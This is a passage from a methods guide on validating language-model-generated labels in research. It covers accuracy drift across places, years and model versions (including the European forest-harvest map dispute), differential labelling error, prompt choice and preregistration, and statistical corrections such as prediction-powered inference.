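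Suppose the protest team decided in advance that its study needs a recall of at least 65%. The estimate is 70%, but the interval begins at 63%, so the team hasn't yet shown that the labels are good enough. If the estimate stayed at 70%, the team would have to check about 1,500 of the reports labelled "no protest", instead of 700, to raise the lower limit to 65%.

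## When a validation stops applying: other places, later years, new model versions

An accuracy figure applies to one product, one population and one period. For generated data, the product is the combination of model version, prompt, settings and the program that converts answers into values. The population is the collection from which the team drew its validation sample. If any of these changes, the old figure may no longer hold.

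### Other places

An accuracy figure for a whole collection can be right and still mislead someone who uses only part of it. Suppose 90,000 of 100,000 news reports are in English and 10,000 are in Swahili, and 12% of each group describe a protest. A model finds 80% of the English protest reports and 40% of the Swahili ones, so its overall recall is 76%. A researcher who uses the model's labels for the Swahili reports to study protests in Tanzania will miss 60% of the relevant reports. A simple random sample of 1,000 reports would contain only about 12 Swahili reports of protests, too few to estimate the model's recall on them reliably.

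Global maps can have the same problem. If a map has been validated only for the world as a whole, Tyukavina and colleagues advise users to be cautious with it in a single region or country and to assess its accuracy there themselves.

*The responsible use of global remote-sensing datasets*, by Fagan, Schwartz and DeFries, gives the example of Global Forest Change, a map of forest loss and gain with about 13,000 citations. The map's makers used 1,500 samples to estimate its accuracy for each biome, a broad zone such as tropical forest. These estimates reveal little about its accuracy in any one country. Statistical models usually do worst in places unlike those in their training data, and map makers seldom publish where their training data came from.

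The most accurate product overall may not be the most accurate in a given region. *Strengthening Land Cover Validation*, a 2026 presentation by Tsendbazar, Tyukavina and colleagues, compared global maps at about 21,000 sample locations. WorldCover had the highest overall accuracy, but GLAD GLC did better in Europe, Eurasia and Oceania. Accuracy also varied across 47 countries with more than 100 sampling units each, though the small number of units was the main limitation of that comparison.

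### The European harvest dispute

Accuracy can also change over time. In 2020, Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues, in *Abrupt Increase in Forest Harvested Area over Europe After 2015*, measured logging in 26 EU countries using Global Forest Change, a map based on Landsat satellite images that gives the year each patch of forest disappeared. The mapped harvest rose suddenly after 2015, by a reported 54% in Finland and 36% in Sweden. The finding caused a political as well as a scientific argument, because the EU was debating its forest strategy and counts on forests to absorb carbon.

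In 2021, *Concerns about reported harvests in European forests*, by Palahí, Valbuena and colleagues, suggested that the map had become better at detecting harvests. Ceccherini's team replied with a new estimate of the increase, 35% plus or minus 16, based on more than 5,000 reference points in Finland and Sweden that people had classified by eye. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), where the team works, compares this with an original estimate of 54% for the two countries together, although the critics give 54% as the figure for Finland alone.

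The team still maintained that harvesting had risen abruptly. It argued that a fault in the map would have produced a jump in every country, but some countries showed none.

*Harvested area did not increase abruptly* (Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues, 2022) tested the map against field records from the national forest inventories of Finland and Sweden. Inventory crews return to the same plots about every five years and record any cutting. The researchers had more than 120,000 observations from 44,000 plots, and for the plots with cutting, they checked whether the map showed a loss of forest.

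The map's recall, the share of harvests it detected, rose abruptly after 2015. It also began to detect many more thinnings, in which foresters remove only some of the trees. When the researchers recalculated the mapped area for 2016 to 2018 as if detection had stayed at its earlier average, the abrupt increase in area disappeared. They estimated that the original study had overstated the increase by 188% in Finland and 851% in Sweden. That implies actual increases of about 19% and 4%, though they caution that their modelled areas still include thinnings and false detections.

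They also answered the argument about other countries by pointing out that the map's algorithm is non-linear, so a change to it can affect one region but not another.

They objected to the new estimate, arguing that "Landsat cannot be used to validate a Landsat-based product". The harvest dates for the 5,000 reference points came partly from Landsat images. If Landsat had become more sensitive, some harvests from before 2016 would appear only in later images, and the reference data would contain the same false increase as the map.

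Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues (2022) replied in the same journal, in *Potentials and limitations of NFIs and remote sensing*. They had used only aerial photographs to decide whether a harvest had taken place, and Landsat only to find the year. The newest Landsat sensor had been in use since 2013, so the satellite had not become more sensitive in 2016. The map's algorithm had changed, but the people who dated the harvests had looked at a record of greenness over time, not at the algorithm's output.

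The reply is convincing about the algorithm. The critics' rule is also stricter than the CEOS protocol, which allows mappers to use the same images for reference data if the labelling is more accurate. But the dispute is about when the harvests happened, and the dates came from Landsat. Any harvest from 2015 that a reader dated to 2016 would add to the apparent increase.

Ceccherini and colleagues also found weaknesses in the critics' test. The inventory and the map gave the same harvest year for only 35% of the matched plots in Finland and 20% in Sweden. Where both gave a year, Breidenbach and colleagues used the map's, so they dated the inventory records partly with the map they were testing. Crews visit only a fifth of the plots each year, so they had not yet visited many of them after 2016. The data for 2016 to 2018 therefore had fewer observations per year than the data for 2011 to 2015,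 by 37% in Finland and 42% in Sweden. The test also didn't fully account for false detections.

These weaknesses make the critics' percentages uncertain, but they don't support the original result. Both sides now accept that the map's algorithm changed between 2015 and 2016 without documentation, and that nobody should measure trends by counting the map's pixels. They still disagree about how much harvesting increased. Official statistics suggest a small increase. According to *Contrary to claims in Nature, harvested area did not increase abruptly* (2022), from Luke, Finland's natural resources institute, they show a moderate rise in Finland and no change in Sweden.

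A similar dispute arose in 2024, when the World Resources Institute reported that the area of tall Nordic forests had shrunk by 20% since 2001. Luke's *The area of tall forests is not declining in Finland and Sweden* rejected that conclusion and warned against judging forest trends from satellite data alone.

### How a better model creates a false trend

The same thing can happen when a team replaces its language model. Suppose a collection has 100,000 news reports from each of two years, and 12% of each year's reports describe a protest. The team labels the first year with a model whose recall is 70%, and the second with a newer model whose recall is 90%. Both models wrongly label 1.7% of the other reports as protests.

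| | First year, old model | Second year, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that describe a protest | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Of these, labelled "protest" | 8,400 | 10,800 |
| Other reports labelled "protest" | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Total labelled "protest" | 9,900 | 12,300 |

The labels show a 24% increase in protests, but that increase did not happen. The new model's count is much closer to the truth than the old model's, so a team that validated only the new model would find nothing wrong with it.

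Correcting the second count with the old model's error rates would give (0.123 − 0.017) / (0.70 − 0.017), or 15.5% of reports, and would enlarge the false increase from 24% to 29%.

Relabelling both years with the new model removes the difference between the models. But the texts may also have changed, for example if protesters adopt new slogans or a newspaper starts publishing shorter reports. The team therefore needs reference labels from both years. Tyukavina and colleagues similarly recommend estimating change from the reference sample rather than by comparing two maps, because the errors in the maps can be larger than the real change.

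They also want map makers to renew the validation with every update. In the CEOS system, stage 3 is a rigorous validation of one version of a map, and stage 4 repeats it for each new version or added year. Few maps reach stage 4, mainly because there is little funding for repeated checks. To save money, mappers can recheck the places where a program detects signs of change and a random selection of the others. Tyukavina and colleagues still recommend rechecking everything every few years, for instance every five.

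Text researchers have an easier task in one respect, because an old news report doesn't change and its reference label stays valid as long as the codebook does. In the earlier protest example, coders found 255 protests among 300 reports labelled "protest" and 28 among 700 others. These labels can also test a new model on the same collection. If it finds 245 of the 255 and 19 of the 28, its recall is 88%.

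That estimate uses the original weights, because the old model's labels determined each report's chance of selection. It is rough because it depends heavily on the 28 reports from the second group. It is valid only if nobody used the 1,000 reports to choose the new model or revise its prompt.

### When a provider changes or withdraws a model

A team can get a different product without changing its own code, because a provider may alter the model, the way it runs or its default settings, as Fang and colleagues note.

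A model's reasoning-effort setting can affect its scores. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score one business plan against another 120 times at low reasoning effort and 120 times at high. The average score was 54.6 at low effort and 65.0 at high, although the texts were the same. If a provider raised the default effort halfway through a project, later plans would seem better than earlier ones.

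When a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can run it again, and this can happen before a paper that relies on the model has passed peer review. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, point out that a researcher can train new human coders with the old codebook, but a later model may not behave like the withdrawn one. They mention that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chat interface in 2025, brought it back and removed it again in 2026.

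After a model is withdrawn, the labels it produced are still as accurate as before. If the team has saved every label and published its reference data, others can still check the accuracy and repeat the statistical analysis. But they can't use the model to label new documents or test a different prompt.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid this problem because the researcher can keep a copy. Results may still vary slightly between computers, because hardware and numerical precision can affect rounding.

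### Two ways to control the variation

Cheng and colleagues developed a workflow, SILICON, that deals with four sources of error in turn: an unclear codebook, unreliable human labels, a poor prompt and an unsuitable model. They tested it on nine tasks from management research, such as classifying business proposals and detecting toxic posts, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa.

The codebook made the largest difference. Research assistants labelled a sample, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules until they agreed on new documents. GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels was 0.1 to 0.5 higher with the revised codebooks than with codebooks adapted from earlier research. The comparison favours the revised codebooks, because the assistants produced the reference labels with them. It therefore shows that the model can follow the revised rules, but not that those rules define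 the concept better.

The people who had helped write the rules also agreed with one another more than people who only received them. When classifying what customers wanted in a conversation, those who had helped write the rules had a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.23 for those who had only received them. Putting the codebook in the system prompt, which sets a model's general instructions, seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

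No model was best at every task. Kappa for detecting where a conversation broke down ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 across seven models using the same codebook and scored against the same reference labels. A team that switches models can't assume the new model will do well on its task because it did well on others.

Cheng and colleagues recommend finding an open-weight backup before labelling the full collection, in case the closed model is withdrawn. Both models label the same sample, and a regression tests whether one matches the human labels more often. In each of the five main tasks where a closed model did best, at least one open-weight model showed no statistically detectable difference from it.

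That is weaker than showing that the two models are equally good. Cheng and colleagues suggest samples of 100 to 200 documents. Even with 200, a difference in accuracy of six percentage points could go undetected if exactly one of the two models is right on 40 of them. In the customer task, the best closed model had a kappa of 0.43 and the best open-weight model only 0.25, yet an open-weight model still passed the test, which compares accuracy instead of kappa. A stricter test would require the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within a limit set in advance.

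Equal accuracy is also not enough to justify switching models partway through a time series. In the earlier protest example, the model missed 3,600 protest reports and wrongly labelled 1,500 other reports as protests, so it counted 10,000 protests. A backup that missed 1,500 and wrongly labelled 3,600 would be equally accurate but would count 14,200. Switching to it would create a false 42% increase in the count, so the team should compare precision and recall too.

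Camuffo and colleagues instead divide the variation into five sources: the definition of the concept, the wording and layout of the prompt, the preferences of different models, the extraction of answers, and the system that runs the models and combines their output. The last source includes differences between repeated runs of the same model and prompt, which are not among SILICON's four sources.

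Most of the evidence for these effects comes from asking language models which of two business models, A or B, was more likely to succeed. Rewording the question without changing its meaning moved the result by up to 28 percentage points, though replacing words with synonyms moved it by about three. In 100 identical runs, the probability that GPT-4o gave to A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude gave the same answer 35% of the time, while two OpenAI models did so 90% of the time.

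The paper's largest shift, 85 points, came from telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of as the company's founder. That arguably changes the question, so it is little evidence of what harmless differences in wording do. The other figures come from very few texts and a judgement with no known right answer. They show that large shifts are possible, but not how common they are when a model applies a clear codebook to thousands of documents.

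SILICON selects the best combination of prompt and model, whereas Camuffo and colleagues use several and take the most common answer as the label. For a single label, their minimum is three wordings of the prompt with ten runs each, or 30 answers per document. They recommend up to five wordings, 20 runs and two models, or 200 answers.

Combining answers from different prompt wordings and runs reduces the influence of any one wording or run, but not of mistakes that all of them share. Labeling 100,000 reports this way would take between 3 million and 20 million answers. A team that combines two commercial models has to revalidate its labels if either provider withdraws or changes its model.

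### What should trigger a new check

Camuffo and colleagues recommend keeping an audit set, a fixed group of documents with known labels. The team runs the model on this set at the start and again after any change to the provider, model version, numerical precision, settings, prompt or the program that reads the answers. Since providers don't announce every change, long projects need regular checks as well, perhaps every three months.

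Researchers need a fairly large audit set to detect small changes. Suppose the set contains 100 protest reports, and a new version finds ten that the old one missed but misses five that the old one found. Recall has risen by five points, with a standard error of nearly four, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the yearly count in the example above would rise from 9,900 to 10,500 even though the number of protests had not changed.

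The documents in an audit set stay the same, so the set can't show whether the model makes more errors on newer ones. Researchers who add a new year, newspaper, country or language therefore need a fresh random sample from the added documents. If they decide to report results for a group that the original validation hardly covered, they need one from that group too.

A sudden jump in the results is another reason to check, especially if it coincides with a new model version. Users can notice that coincidence only if the dataset records which version produced each label and when. For the same reason, Fagan and colleagues want map makers to keep a public list of known problems. Such a list might have warned Ceccherini's team about the change in the forest map's algorithm.

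A change to the codebook requires the most work, because the reference labels may no longer be right either. If a team decides that strikes now count as protests, its coders have to relabel the reports about strikes in the validation sample before the team can measure the model's accuracy again.

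## How labelling errors change scientific conclusions

Researchers mostly use generated labels to make comparisons, for example to find out whether protests are more common in one country than in another. How labelling errors affect a comparison depends on whether they are equally common on both sides. Errors are called differential if their rate varies with another variable in the analysis, such as language, country or year. Differential errors can make an effect appear where there is none, even when overall accuracy is high.

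### Errors that are equally common in every group

When a study compares the share of protest reports in two countries, the label is the outcome. If recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both countries, then on average:

difference in labelled shares = (recall − false-positive rate) × true difference

With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8.9. These errors may hide a small difference, but on average they will not create one.

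The label can also be the explanatory variable, as in a study of whether protest reports attract more reader comments than other reports. The reports labelled "protest" include some that describe no protest, and the remaining reports include some missed protests, so the two groups look more alike than they should. If the errors have nothing to do with the number of comments:

difference between labelled groups = (precision − share of protests among the rest) × true difference

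In the earlier example of 100,000 news reports, precision was 85% and 4% of the reports not labelled as protests were missed protests, so the estimated difference would be 81% of the true difference. If the same model labelled a collection in which only 2% of reports described a protest, precision would fall to 46% and the estimate would be only 45% of the true difference. This problem doesn't arise when the label is used as the outcome, because the first formula doesn't depend on how common the class is.

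Evenly spread errors can still create a false effect if the label serves as a control. Suppose articles about protests attract more comments than other articles, and one newspaper prints more protest articles than another. A study comparing the number of comments per article at the two newspapers might adjust for this using a language model's labels of which articles are about protests. Because the labels are imperfect, the adjustment removes only part of the effect of protests, and the remainder looks like a difference between the newspapers.

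### Differential error

Now suppose that protests make up 12% of news reports in both English and Indonesian, but a model finds fewer of the Indonesian ones.

| | English | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| True share of protest reports | 12% | 12% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Share labelled "protest" | 11.7% | 8.1% |

With 5,000 reports in each language, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 percentage points. The false difference of 3.6 points is about six times as large, so a researcher would be almost certain that protests were more common in the English reports. With ten times as many labelled reports, the false difference would be 19 times the standard error. The model's overall accuracy is 96%, which would not worry most readers.

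The same errors can also reverse a real difference. If 15% of the Indonesian reports described a protest, the model would label 9.9% of the Indonesian reports as protests, which is still a smaller share than in English. The true Indonesian share would have to reach 18% before the two languages looked equal.

To find differential error, a team needs reference labels from each group it compares, and Fang and colleagues advise stratifying the checked sample by those groups. About 50 protest reports per language would usually reveal a gap as large as this one. If recall were instead 90% in one language and 85% in the other, checking 330 protest reports per language would have only a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. Yet with 100,000 reports in each language, that gap would create a false difference of about four standard errors.

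When the label is the explanatory variable, the danger is that errors related to the outcome can create a false effect. Suppose protest reports and other reports both attract 20 comments on average, but the reports that the model wrongly labels "protest" are angry ones that average 60. With the error matrix from the 100,000 reports, those labelled "protest" would average 26 comments and the rest about 19, even though protests make no difference to the number of comments.

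Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, state the condition for an unbiased regression when the label is the outcome: the errors must average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. They illustrate what happens otherwise with 10,000 simulated patients, some of whom take a new antibiotic that multiplies the odds of a bad reaction by 2.7. Three imaginary annotators read the patients' notes for signs of a reaction:

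- The first is 85% accurate and makes errors at random. The drug appears to multiply the odds by 1.9.
- The second is 93.6% accurate but misses 25% of reactions among patients on the drug and 1% among the others. The drug appears to multiply the odds by only 1.4.
- The third is 93.8% accurate but misses 3% of reactions among patients on the drug and 30% among the others. The drug appears to multiply the odds by 4.2.

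The least accurate annotator's labels give the estimate closest to the drug's true risk. The other two annotators are almost equally accurate, but one's labels make the drug look much safer than it is, and the other's make it look much more dangerous.

### An experiment with 2,361 hypotheses

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change conclusions drawn from real texts. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets. One task was to decide whether sentences in British party manifestos lean left or right on economics. Eighteen models, including GPT-4o and various sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

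The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses. For each one, they divided the texts into two groups and tested whether a label was more common in one of them. They grouped some texts by information about them, such as whether a manifesto came from the Conservatives or Labour, and others by keywords, such as whether a tweet mentioned "Trump". They ran each comparison with the human or other reference labels, and again with every set of model labels.

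A model's labels could produce a significant difference where the reference labels showed none, miss one that the reference labels showed, or reverse its direction. Baumann and colleagues combined the three rates into one measure of risk:

risk = (false effects + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

The rate of false effects covers only hypotheses where the reference labels show no significant difference, and the other two rates cover only hypotheses where the reference labels show a significant difference. Dividing by two gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight.

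| Source of labels | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.2, smallest version | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about 50%. For Llama, the risk fell from 50% with the smallest version to 37% with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but only to 32% with 70 billion. The risk also varied widely by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by about 40% on average.

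High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task based on essays, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 but led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement among human coders didn't predict low risk either, and neither did passing the alternative annotator test described earlier.

Baumann and colleagues also used a regression to find which factors were associated with wrong conclusions. The regression explained only 15% of the variation, so a researcher could not use these factors to predict reliably which conclusions would be wrong. Of the explained variation, 57% came from whether the original analysis had found a significant difference, 21% from the task, 10% from how close the result was to the significance threshold, and 8% from F1. Whether the prompt included examples contributed only 0.1%.

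### What the 31% means

Baumann and colleagues treat an effect as real if it is significant with the reference labels. If a comparison has a p-value of 0.04 with those labels and 0.06 with a model's, it counts as an error because the two values fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold, even though the two estimates may be nearly the same. Close to the threshold, the rate of false effects approached 70%. Such cases explain part of the 31%, but the researchers also found many errors far from the threshold. They report that their figures changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the reference results.

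Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, to make the reference labels more reliable. This probably made the tasks easier than real ones. Nakamura and colleagues compared models with one human coder at a time. In the seven studies where their coders agreed best, the models matched that coder on 89% of texts where the other two coders agreed, but only 66% where they disagreed. Baumann and colleagues could not filter more than a dozen of their tasks this way, because those tasks had only one human label per text. Any mistakes in those labels would count against the models.

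Separate error rates for true and false hypotheses are more informative than their average, which hides a large difference between them. Suppose four out of five hypotheses in a field are false. With the rates in the table, GPT-4o's labels would lead to a wrong conclusion 28% of the time. Random labels would do so only 26% of the time, because they rarely show any difference at all. GPT-4o's labels are still more useful, since they reveal about two-thirds of the real differences. The most worrying figure is GPT-4o's 26% rate of false effects, because a significance test at the usual threshold should limit that rate to about 5%.

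The choice of hypotheses may also have raised the risk. Just over half of them compared texts that contained a keyword with texts that didn't, and the keyword was part of the text the model labelled. If a model tends to label any tweet that mentions Trump as hostile, its errors will differ between tweets that mention him and tweets that don't. Comparisons between authors or years may be less prone to this problem.

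Finally, all 18 models are out of date, and they had to answer in at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words), so they could not reason through a difficult text first. The exact percentages should not be applied to current models, but later studies have found the same kinds of error.

### Evidence from newer models

The closest thing to a repeat with recent models comes from Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*. In one task, five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, labelled about 2,900 tweets by American legislators as civil or uncivil, each with and without examples in the prompt. The researchers then estimated which party was more uncivil, adjusting for the legislators' gender and chamber.

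The human labels suggested that Republicans were less uncivil, but all ten sets of model labels suggested that they were more uncivil, eight of them significantly. In the worst case, GPT-5.5-mini without examples, 48% of the labels differed from the human ones, and the errors were related to party. The same model with examples was the most accurate of the ten, but its labels still showed a party difference in the opposite direction from the human labels.

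The human labels could also be wrong. If the coders were more lenient towards one party, the models might be closer to the truth. RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model that the researchers trained on the human labels, gave nearly the same estimate as those labels, but it may have learned only how these coders judged incivility. Whichever labels were more accurate, the estimate depended on who or what did the labelling.

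The models did better on the other two tasks. In one, which measured how often articles conveyed a political threat over the years, GPT-5.5 with examples closely matched the human result, though some other models overstated or understated the trend. In the other, which tested whether incumbents ran more attack advertisements, the best models matched the human result and the rest overestimated the effect. Three tasks are too few to replace Baumann's error rates, but they show that a newer model doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion.

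Yang and Wang re-analysed two published studies with eight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The first study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools. Based on human graders' scores, the programme improved pupils' writing about social studies, with an effect size of 0.44. With the models' scores, the effect was always positive and significant, but it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Some shrinkage is expected, because random errors spread the scores out and make any improvement look smaller relative to that spread. But the largest effect came from Gemma 3, whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones, even though another model had the highest correlation, at 0.73.

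The second study tested whether Russian state television credited officials with good economic news more often than it blamed them for bad news. The original labels, from crowd workers, showed that it did. Labels from some of the eight models supported this finding, but labels from two showed the opposite. Gemma 3, one of those two, labelled half of the news items differently from one of the models that supported the finding. Here too, the original labels are open to doubt, because in the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, recent models agreed with the three PhD students who coded the texts more than crowd workers did.

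For a larger project covering 14 published political science studies, Yang (2025) reports that relabelling the texts with language models produced highly variable estimates and often changed the original conclusions. According to a summary of the project, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, 15 models produced more than 300 million labels. Their agreement with the original labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.69.

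Some of the original labels came from older software, so low agreement with them doesn't always mean that the language model was wrong. Human coders also disagree with each other, and replacing one with another might change a study's conclusions too. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera criticise an earlier comparison for setting several models against a single pool of crowd workers, which made human labels look more stable than they might be. A fair test would compare several models with several separately recruited teams of coders.

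### Choosing a prompt for its result

If different prompts lead to different conclusions, a researcher can keep trying prompts until one gives the desired result. This resembles p-hacking, in which researchers try different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result, except that here they change the data instead of the analysis. Relabelling a collection with a new prompt may cost a few dollars, far less than hiring a new team of coders for each attempt.

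Baumann and colleagues tested how much the choice of model and prompt could change a study's conclusions, using roughly 90 to 126 combinations per task. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. For hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination created a false effect in 70% of cases and hid a real one in 68%.

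These figures describe what a determined researcher could do with many attempts, but even a few attempts add considerable risk. If each attempt independently had a 26% chance of producing a false effect, five attempts would produce at least one 78% of the time. Similar prompts tend to produce similar errors, so the real figure would be lower.

A researcher can select prompts by their results without intending to deceive anyone, for example by revising the prompt after a surprising result but leaving it alone after an expected one. Readers of the paper see one reasonable prompt and can't tell how many others the researcher tried.

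No prompt is generally accepted as best, which would remove this freedom. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work*, tested six open-weight models on four political science tasks. They varied model size and whether the prompt included examples, told the model to adopt a role, or told it to reason step by step. No model or prompt style was consistently best, and the effect of one choice depended on the others. This may explain why prompt style contributed so little to Baumann's regression even though changing the prompt could reverse a result. A style that helps in one task and harms in another has little effect on average. Carlson and Burbano (2025), in *The Use of LLMs to Annotate Data in Management Research*, also found that changing the prompt can significantly affect later analyses.

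A team can instead choose the prompt by its accuracy against human labels, before looking at the study's results. McLaren and colleagues recommend freezing the instructions before comparing models, and using a separate test set if the team has revised the prompt. The team then has less opportunity to favour a particular result. It may still pick a prompt with differential error, so it should compare error rates between groups as well as overall accuracy.

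### Preregistration

Preregistration means filing a dated plan before the analysis. Baumann and colleagues want the plan to include the hypotheses and statistical tests, along with the model, prompt and settings or the procedure for choosing them. If the team will combine several models by vote, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera want the plan to specify the voting rule and how to handle ties.

Registering a procedure for choosing a model is often more practical than naming one model, which the provider may withdraw before the study is finished. For example, the team could list three models in its plan and commit to using the one with the highest F1 on 500 human-labelled reports. The team should also specify how it will treat refusals and unreadable answers, because those decisions can change the results.

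Preregistration works less well for existing texts than for a new experiment. A psychologist can't know the results of an experiment before running it, but a researcher with a collection of old news reports can label them in an afternoon and then register the prompt that gave the most favourable results. To make this harder, researchers can commit in the plan to reporting results from several models and prompts. Where possible, they can also register the plan before they have access to the texts.

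Preregistration also doesn't correct a model's own errors. A team that preregisters the model from the English and Indonesian example and follows its plan exactly will still find a false difference of six standard errors.

### When several models agree

Yang and Wang recommend repeating the main analysis with several strong models. If the results differ, the conclusion depends on the choice of model, and a checked sample can help to determine which model is wrong. If the results agree, it is less likely that the researcher picked a favourable model or that an error peculiar to one model explains the finding.

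Agreement across models and prompts is much weaker evidence that the conclusion is true. In the study of legislators' tweets, a researcher who tried all ten combinations of model and prompt would have found a result in the same direction every time. Without human labels, this would have looked robust.

The models agreed partly because they made the same mistakes. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera took the tweets that at least one of two models had mislabelled and calculated what share both had mislabelled. Among the five most accurate combinations, this share averaged 52%, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. All five were wrong about 298 tweets, a tenth of the total. RoBERTa labelled 182 of those correctly, but in a majority vote it would have been outvoted on every one. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that combining models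 can reinforce a tendency they share.

Disagreement between models helps researchers find ambiguous texts. Nakamura and colleagues estimated how often two models picked at random would give a text different labels. In the studies where their human coders agreed most, the estimate was 7.5% for texts that all the coders labelled the same way and 25% for texts they labelled differently.

Some texts could reasonably be put in more than one class. One proposal is to show this ambiguity in the results instead of forcing every text into a single class. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 reports clearly describe a protest, and another 500 could reasonably be read as describing one or not. The share of reports that describe a protest is between 10% and 15%, depending on how the ambiguous ones are counted. Researchers can estimate the number of ambiguous texts in a large collection from disagreement between models,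 and correct the estimate with a random sample that people have read.

If these ranges don't overlap for two countries, ambiguity alone can't explain the difference between them. But the simplest version of the method assumes that all the clear texts are labelled correctly. If every model misses the same clearly described protests in Indonesian, the range for Indonesian will be too low, and the researcher will see no disagreement between the models that would reveal the error.

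## Combining many generated labels with a few checked ones

A team can use a random sample checked against reference labels to correct its results as well as to measure accuracy. Several similar methods do this by calculating the result from all the generated labels, using the checked sample to estimate how far labelling errors have shifted it, and removing that shift.

### The simplest correction

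To estimate the share of documents in a class, count each label as 1 if the document belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

corrected share = mean of all generated labels + mean of (reference label − generated label) in the sample

In the earlier example of 100,000 news reports, the model labelled 10% as protests. This time the team checks a simple random sample of 1,000, and the coders find 36 missed protests and 15 false alarms. The coders' label minus the model's is +1 for each miss, −1 for each false alarm and 0 for every other report, so the mean difference is (36 − 15) / 1,000, or 0.021. Adding this to the model's 10% gives a corrected share of 12.1%.

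The margin of error depends on how much these differences vary:

1. Their variance is (36 + 15) / 1,000 − 0.021², or 0.0506.
2. The standard error is √(0.0506 / 1,000), or 0.0071.
3. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points.

The team could instead use only the coders' labels. If 121 of the 1,000 reports describe a protest, the estimate is again 12.1%, but the margin is 2.0 points. Reducing the margin to 1.4 points would take about 2,100 labels. The correction is more precise because only 51 of the 1,000 differences are nonzero, while 121 of the coders' labels are 1.

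The advantage can disappear when a class is rare. If only 2% of the reports described a protest and the model had the same recall and false-positive rate, there would be more labelling errors than protests, and the correction would be less precise than the coders' labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight, w, that avoids this:

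corrected share = w × mean of all generated labels + mean of (reference label − w × generated label) in the sample

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance, and a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. For a yes-or-no label in a large collection, the best weight is the precision minus the share of protests among the reports not labelled "protest". With 1,000 checks, the margins in percentage points are:

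| Method | 12.1% of reports describe a protest | 2% of reports describe a protest |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.02 | 0.87 |
| Simple correction | 1.39 | 0.93 |
| Correction with the best weight | 1.35 (weight 0.81) | 0.72 (weight 0.45) |

In practice, the team has to estimate the best weight from the sample, which adds some uncertainty if the sample is small.

The simple correction is much older than language models. Survey statisticians call it the difference estimator, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. A farm survey, for example, could average every farm's acreage from an old register, remeasure a few farms, and add the average difference (new minus old) for those farms to the register average.

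### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend this idea from averages to medians, regressions and many other statistics. Their method, prediction-powered inference, needs a small set of items with both reference and generated labels, and a much larger set with only generated labels. It has three steps:

1. Calculate the result from the generated labels in the large set.
2. Use the small set to estimate how much the labelling errors change that result. This estimate is called the rectifier.
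3. Subtract the rectifier, and widen the confidence interval to allow for the uncertainty in both steps.

For an average, the margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the generated labels / N)

where n is the number of checked items and N is the number of unchecked ones. Since N is usually far larger, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term. A more accurate model therefore gives a narrower interval, but labelling another million documents hardly helps.

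The method makes no assumption about how accurate the model is or where it makes mistakes. In its basic form, it assumes that both sets come from the same population and that nobody used the checked items to build the model or revise the prompt.

For a linear regression, the correction takes two regressions. In the earlier example, the model finds 90% of English protest reports but only 60% of Indonesian ones, and protests make up 12% of the reports in each language. The first regression uses all the generated labels and estimates that the share of protests is 3.6 percentage points lower in Indonesian. The second uses only the checked reports, and its outcome is the error (generated label minus reference label). On average, the errors lower the share by 0.3 points in English and 3.9 points in Indonesian, a difference of 3.6 points. Subtracting this difference in errors from the first estimate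 leaves no difference between the languages.

With 5,000 reports per language, of which coders have checked 500, the corrected difference has a margin of about 2.6 points. The coders' labels alone would give a margin of about 4 points. The uncorrected labels would give a margin of only 1.2 points, but the interval would be centered on the wrong value.

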